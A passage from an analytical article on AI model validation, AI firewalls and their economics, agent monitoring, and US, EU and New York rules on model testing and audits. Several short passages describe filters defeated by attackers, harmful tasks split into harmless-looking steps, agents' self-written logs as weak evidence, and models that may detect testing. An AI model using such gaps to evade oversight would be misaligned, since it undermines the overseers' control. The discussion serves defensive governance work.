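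Singer appears to have compared accuracy on ordinary images with accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 categories, the best retrained models of 2020 scored about 68 percent on ordinary images and about 38 percent under attack. The 38 percent figure may be the source of his number.

Even with the corrected figures, Singer has an argument. A fall in accuracy from 95 to 87 percent means 80,000 extra mistakes per million ordinary images. If attacks are rare, that is a lot of mistakes for protection that is seldom needed, and a separate filter could cause far fewer.

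### The price of false alarms

The advantage of filtering depends on how often the filter stops good inputs. When Singer argued for decoupling, he put the share of bad inputs at 0.001 percent, or ten in a million. If a firewall catches all ten but also stops 0.1 percent of the good inputs, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 100 will be real. That is much better than 80,000 extra mistakes, but somebody has to review the alarms, or about 1,000 legitimate customers will be blocked.

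Leaving aside the cost of running the software, this firewall pays for itself only if letting a bad input through costs more than 100 times as much as a false alarm. That may be true for large bank transfers, but it is unlikely for advertising. Ordinary data errors are a more promising target because they are more common. If one record in 1,000 is corrupted, about half of the same firewall's alarms will be correct.

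Robust Intelligence does not seem to have published false-alarm rates for its firewall, so buyers would have to measure them on their own data. They could begin by letting the firewall raise alerts without blocking anything. They would also need to measure the delay it adds and decide whether the model should stop or run unprotected if the firewall fails.

### Filtering language models

In January 2023 a consulting company that was about to sign a seven-figure contract told Singer that language models might have made his product irrelevant. According to Sequoia Capital, he gave a team of two engineers, led by Oshiba, six weeks to build a prototype firewall for language models. Within six months the whole company was working on the problem.

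Because a prompt can be any text, the new version had to analyze the text's meaning instead of comparing values with their usual range. According to Harvard Magazine, it also began to check the model's answers. An output filter can detect a credit card number in an answer regardless of how the user obtained it. But the filter delays the answer because it has to check the text before the user sees it, and it can't detect a plausible falsehood without something to check it against.

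Determined attackers have defeated published filters, including Nvidia's, which Singer's own researchers got past in 2023. Singer accepts that some risk will remain and expects the contest between attackers and defenders never to end. Asked on What's Your Problem what he would be working on in five years, he said he hoped to still be hacking away at the same problem. This is a realistic view of security, but a company can't sensibly accept a risk without some idea of its size, and a filter's success against known attacks is little evidence that it will stop the next one.

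On the same podcast, Singer's first recommendation was to test a model thoroughly before use, and his second was to restrict it to the smallest task that does the job. He did not present the firewall as the main defence. Restriction offers protection that no filter can match, because a model with no access to customer records cannot leak them, whatever the prompt.

### Agents

That advice is harder to follow with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Cisco’s president, Jeetu Patel, told Narcisi (2026) in *Cisco’s Jeetu Patel* that an agent needs access to a company’s tools to be useful, but the company must trust it before granting that access, and trust is currently low.

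In *Firewalling the AI Era*, a post on Cisco's blog, Chuvakin (2026) gives the example of asking an agent to fix a program that fails to build. The request can lead to hundreds of interactions as the agent reads files, downloads software, changes code and runs tests. Each connection may be permitted even if the agent is doing something it shouldn't. A conventional network firewall checks connections rather than their purpose, so it may not distinguish reading a code repository from rewriting it. Chuvakin therefore wants security teams to judge whole tasks. An AI firewall that checks one prompt at a time has a similar weakness, since a harmful task can consist of steps that look harmless.

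Chuvakin also points out that an agent writes its own logs, which makes them poor evidence when the agent is under investigation. Continuous testing depends on logs, so for agents it needs records from other sources, such as the network or the tools they use. Network records are also incomplete, because some actions never cross the network and encryption hides the content of others.

Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and introduced AI Defense, its product for these problems, in 2025. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, write that it includes an overview of a company's AI systems, scans of their components and algorithmic red teaming. In November 2026 Cisco announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would strengthen the red teaming. Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*,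 reports some precautions against misuse: the tests may attack only authorized targets, a named operator is responsible for each one, and Cisco promises a full audit trail.

The same announcement by Cisco (2026) covered tools for observing agents. Cisco's *Securing Agentic AI at Enterprise Scale* (2026) describes the guardrails on the company's internal AI platform, which cover prompts, answers, tool calls and movements of sensitive data. This approach still resembles Singer's programme of testing first, then monitoring and filtering, but the filter now has to assess actions as well as text.

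Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. Guardrails that wrongly stop one harmless action in 1,000 will also interrupt about 18 percent of such tasks, and a company that loosens them to avoid this will let more of the harmful actions through.

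## How the argument fits risk-management frameworks and law

US bank regulators asked for much of Singer's programme eight years before he co-founded Robust Intelligence. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models banks use. The OCC (2011) wrote that banks should test a model on extreme inputs to learn where it becomes unstable. People with no stake in the result should validate the model, and the checks should continue after it goes into use, with a review at least once a year. The same guidance applied to models from outside vendors. Monitoring included confirming that incoming data was still accurate and complete, which should catch errors such as a year of birth in the age field.

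The regulators also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, and may think the risk is low simply because the model's decisions seem to be turning out well. Zillow faced this problem ten years later, when its pricing errors were for a time in its favour.

Singer added automation and speed to the kind of validation described in the 2011 guidance. A yearly review may suit a bank with a few dozen slowly changing models, but not a company that keeps retraining thousands. He also addressed attackers, whom the guidance did not discuss, and added the AI firewall.

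The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Under the new guidance, sound practice still generally means validating a model before its first use and monitoring it afterwards, but each bank decides how often. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

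The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are changing so fast. That leaves bankers to sort out many of the hardest questions themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, includes the regulators' promise to ask for information about how banks use AI. Later that year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for what it calls Super Intelligence, which includes agents. The framework has headings for testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge.

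### The NIST framework

Outside banking, the best-known American guide to managing AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurement standards, published the voluntary framework in January 2023 at Congress's direction. It divides risk management into four functions, and automated tests are much more useful for some of them than for others.

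| Function | What the organization does | What automated tests contribute | What they leave to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and responsibilities and builds a culture of managing risk | Records of whether teams ran the required tests | Who may stop a launch, and who answers for harm |
| Map | Establishes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect | Occasional evidence of a hidden assumption | Whether to use AI for this purpose at all |
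| Measure | Analyzes, benchmarks and monitors the risks | Most of the numbers on accuracy, drift, bias and attacks | Harms that nobody has found a way to count |
| Manage | Sets priorities and devotes resources to the risks | Alarms and severity scores, or blocking if there is a firewall | How much risk to accept, and when to withdraw the system |

Tests of the insurer's model for predicting hospitalization can show that a mistyped age distorts the prediction or that the model works badly for women, but they can't settle whether an insurer should use such predictions to turn people away.

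*A Guide to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, which Robust Intelligence published on the day NIST released the framework in 2023, called continuous validation "the best way to adhere" to it. The unsigned post does not compare continuous validation with any alternative, and it ends by offering a product demonstration.

NIST's text supports part of the claim. Under Measure, NIST writes that organizations should test AI systems before deployment and regularly while they operate. It also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. But NIST accepts qualitative methods as well as quantitative ones, and Measure is only one of four functions. A company could run all of Robust Intelligence's tests every night and still have nobody with the authority to switch a model off. Continuous validation is a good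 way to do much of Measure and some of Manage, but Robust Intelligence claims more for it.

Other sellers of automated tests have made more careful claims. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the documentation for a tool that automatically attacks language models, links the tool to Map, Measure and Manage but not to Govern. CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI*, an EU page about the testing company QuantPi, says that automated testing "does not remove human judgment". QuantPi gives engineers, lawyers and directors different views of the same results, so a director can trace a statement about risk to a particular test.

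Robust Intelligence also helped NIST with a more technical document, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its employees Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce worked on the January 2024 edition, which added generative AI (Robust Intelligence, 2024). Both also co-wrote the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Cisco, which by then owned Robust Intelligence, describes four aims that an attacker may have: to make a system unavailable, to make its outputs wrong, to extract private information or, with generative AI, to misuse the system to produce harmful content.

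A shared vocabulary helps testers compare results. The company's part in it is evidence of expertise, but not an endorsement of the company's products. Cisco's summary lists real-time detection of malicious prompts, which Cisco sells, as one of the remedies.

### Validation instead of explanation

Regulators have often asked for an explanation of how a model reaches its decisions, rather than for tests. In April 2022 Robust Intelligence's *Why model validation can end the AI explainability crisis* argued that this was the wrong demand. The post names no author and relies heavily on a Fortune article by Jeremy Kahn. Kahn reported on researchers from Harvard, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Drexel who studied methods for explaining a model's output. They found that people in practice tended to choose whichever explanation suited what they already believed.

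The company concluded that businesses should test models instead of trying to explain them. It added that explanations can mislead, reveal private training data or help a competitor copy the model. Then it presented its own testing product as the solution.

The finding is a good reason to distrust explanations as proof that a model works, but explanations have other uses. Suppose a lender's model is right 95 percent of the time. A rejected applicant can't learn from a test report whether the model was wrong about her. If the lender says it refused her because of a missed payment in March, she can check whether she missed one. US law entitles rejected loan applicants to specific reasons, and good test results do not release the lender from that duty.

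Feldman and Benoliel, who have no product to sell, make a more complete case for validation in *Beyond Explainability* (2025). They sort AI-generated knowledge by whether it is valid and whether people can explain it, and argue that validation can make a system fairer, safer and more trustworthy even where explanation is limited. They would combine validation before and after deployment with outside audits, common standards and legal liability. Testing alone doesn't give a company a reason to act on bad results, but liability does, because the company has to pay for its model's mistakes.

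### The executive order of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which endorsed testing AI and monitoring its performance after deployment. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, including one for NIST to write guidelines for red teaming. It also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red teaming.

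The same day, Robust Intelligence's *The White House Executive Order on AI* (2023), another unsigned post, argued for automating red teaming because doing it manually does not scale. The company recommended that companies test the model, then the application built on it, and keep testing after release.

The post also recommends, as a rule of thumb, that a team spend under 10 percent of its time using tools to get 90 percent of the testing done, and the rest finding the last 10 percent of odd cases by hand. The manual work would take at least nine times as long and cover one ninth as much testing, so each unit of it would take at least 81 times as long. The company gave no data for the rule. If it is roughly right, a budget that covers only automated tests leaves out nearly all the work on the odd cases that worry Singer most.

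According to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023), some security specialists worried more broadly that policymakers were relying too heavily on red teams to solve every problem of AI safety and security. Someone still has to fix the weaknesses a red team finds.

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Robust Intelligence had warned in its *AI Governance Policy Roundup (November 2023)* that a later president could overturn the order and that Congress would have to legislate. The Cloud Security Alliance's 2023 article *Biden's Sweeping AI Executive Order Is Here. Is the Cybersecurity Industry Ready?* now carries a note about the revocation.

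### Did the law come to require outside tests?

At the end of his Practical AI interview, around New Year 2022, Singer predicted that in "just a few years" regulation would require any organization using AI in ways that can affect people to undergo third-party stress testing. The hosts suggested revisiting the prediction in 2025.

New York City had already passed a law of this kind, Local Law 144 of 2021, for automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* explains that an employer must obtain a bias audit no more than a year before using the tool and publish a summary of the audit.

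The audit is much narrower than a stress test and doesn't cover drift, corrupted data or attacks. Its main figure, the impact ratio, compares selection rates in the same way as Robust Intelligence's parity test. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. That is below Robust Intelligence's default minimum, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

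New York City's AI hiring law has also worked badly. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it was unclear which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in another 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer may decide that its tool falls outside the definition, and outsiders can't easily check. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an official audit of the city's enforcement, which suggested that the city's reviews were not robust and may have missed violations.

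The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring everything Singer recommends. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must test each system before selling it and manage its risks throughout its life. They must make it suitably accurate and robust, protect it against adversarial input, and collect data on its performance after sale. They also need a conformity assessment before the sale, which is a documented check that the system meets these requirements.

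But for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out that check itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

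The United States still has no general requirement to validate and stress test AI models. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on oversight of new AI models. The White House later issued one on finding vulnerabilities, benchmarking models and giving the government access before public release. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the order in *New executive order strengthens AI oversight and cybersecurity as technology advances*, but asked Congress to make the protections mandatory. The order is about the most advanced models, while Singer's forecast would also have covered an ordinary insurer's pricing model.

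His first forecast was therefore wrong for both 2025 and the end of 2026. He was right that lawmakers would take up testing, but he overestimated how fast they would act, how widely the rules would apply and how often they would require outside testing. He described the situation more accurately in 2023, when he said on What's Your Problem that many companies had set up internal compliance processes ahead of federal regulation and were deciding for themselves how to think about AI risk.

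### Did nearly every company get an AI firewall?

Singer also predicted that in three years it would be hard to find a company that did not protect its models with an AI firewall, though not necessarily one from Robust Intelligence.

There seems to be no good count of AI firewalls, but a related survey suggests the forecast was wrong. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, which Cisco quotes, appeared almost exactly three years after the interview and found that only 37 percent of organizations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. An organization could have a firewall without such a process, but it is unlikely that nearly all organizations had one when so few assessed their AI tools. The Forum's 2026 edition put the share with such a process at 64 percent.

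The result depends somewhat on what counts as a firewall. Large cloud companies now offer filters with the language models they host, so a customer may have a filter without buying a separate product. Singer's original firewall was for conventional models, and there is no sign that it became universal.

### One-off approval or continuous evaluation

By 2026, testing AI after deployment had prominent supporters outside Singer's company. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a Fortune commentary, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), that regulators pay too much attention to what a system can do before release and too little to what it does afterwards. He pointed out that anyone testing a system before release would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. He would keep advance testing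 as a baseline but centre oversight on continuous, independent assessment of real behaviour, and set stricter requirements for systems with more impact and autonomy. Companies that monitor in good faith and quickly disclose and repair failures would get some legal protection.

He thinks the EU's approach has the wrong emphasis, since it requires monitoring but puts most of its weight on approval before sale.

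The comparison with crime is weaker than the argument about unknown tools. Societies restrict people in advance when mistakes could be serious, for example by licensing doctors and drivers, as Stoica acknowledges. AI can also do harm on a larger scale before anyone reacts. If a million people use a new system on its first day and it seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, 100 people are harmed before evaluators begin reviewing the logs. Continuous evaluation suits harms that are small, frequent and reversible. For rare disasters, testing before release and limits on what the system can do matter more, even though passing a test guarantees little, as Stanovsky and colleagues argue.

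Speakers at an AI summit in Singapore the same month raised similar ideas. Galvez (2026), in *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance*, reports that they wanted accredited third parties to keep evaluating deployed agents, and also wanted controls that act while an agent runs. The speakers included Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, Dawn Song of Berkeley and April Chin, who runs the testing company Resaro.

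The case is strong for agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on which tools and data it can reach, and these change after release. If a model can detect that it is being tested, that is another reason to examine its real use. But outside evaluators need access to usage logs, which may contain medical records or trade secrets. If a rule called for continuous independent evaluation without settling who may see the logs, companies would probably end up evaluating themselves.

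### Who should do the testing

Many of the people who call for more testing sell it. Singer forecast a law requiring third-party tests, which would have made almost every user of AI a possible customer. He readily agreed when the host of What's Your Problem remarked that Singer sold the remedy for the failures he was describing. Chin's company also sells tests, and Stoica is executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models by having users compare their answers.

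A commercial interest doesn't make an argument false. Bank regulators had nothing to sell when they called for independent validation and continued monitoring in 2011. But they didn't ask for anything like an AI firewall. The case for firewalls comes mostly from companies that sell them, so buyers should demand better evidence for firewalls than for tests.

A company that sells fixes for model flaws has a reason to find many and make them sound serious, while a tester hired by the model's owner has a reason to find few, because an owner who dislikes the report can hire someone else next year. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on why the customer is buying. A company that tests voluntarily wants to know what is wrong, but one that tests because the law requires it may only want a certificate and so prefer a lenient tester. Making tests mandatory could therefore make them less honest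 unless the law also addresses who chooses and pays the tester.

New York's rule partly addresses this. Robust Intelligence's *Bias Audits NYC and Beyond* explains that an auditor must not have taken part in using, developing or distributing the tool. This would arguably disqualify a company whose firewall corrects a hiring tool's inputs, since the company helps to run the tool. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit from their vendor complies with the law. But the employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

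Singer argues that one team should build a model and another should protect it. By the same logic, the company that protects a system should not also certify that the protection works.

An experiment on pollution audits suggests how to arrange this. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

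AI regulators could copy the arrangement, with a common fund and a second tester who repeats a sample of the tests. It might be harder to run for AI than for chimneys, because two testers may disagree about what counts as a failure in a language model. They are less likely to disagree about models with clear right answers, such as fraud detectors. Testers could also work on the customer's premises, where Robust Intelligence's software often ran.
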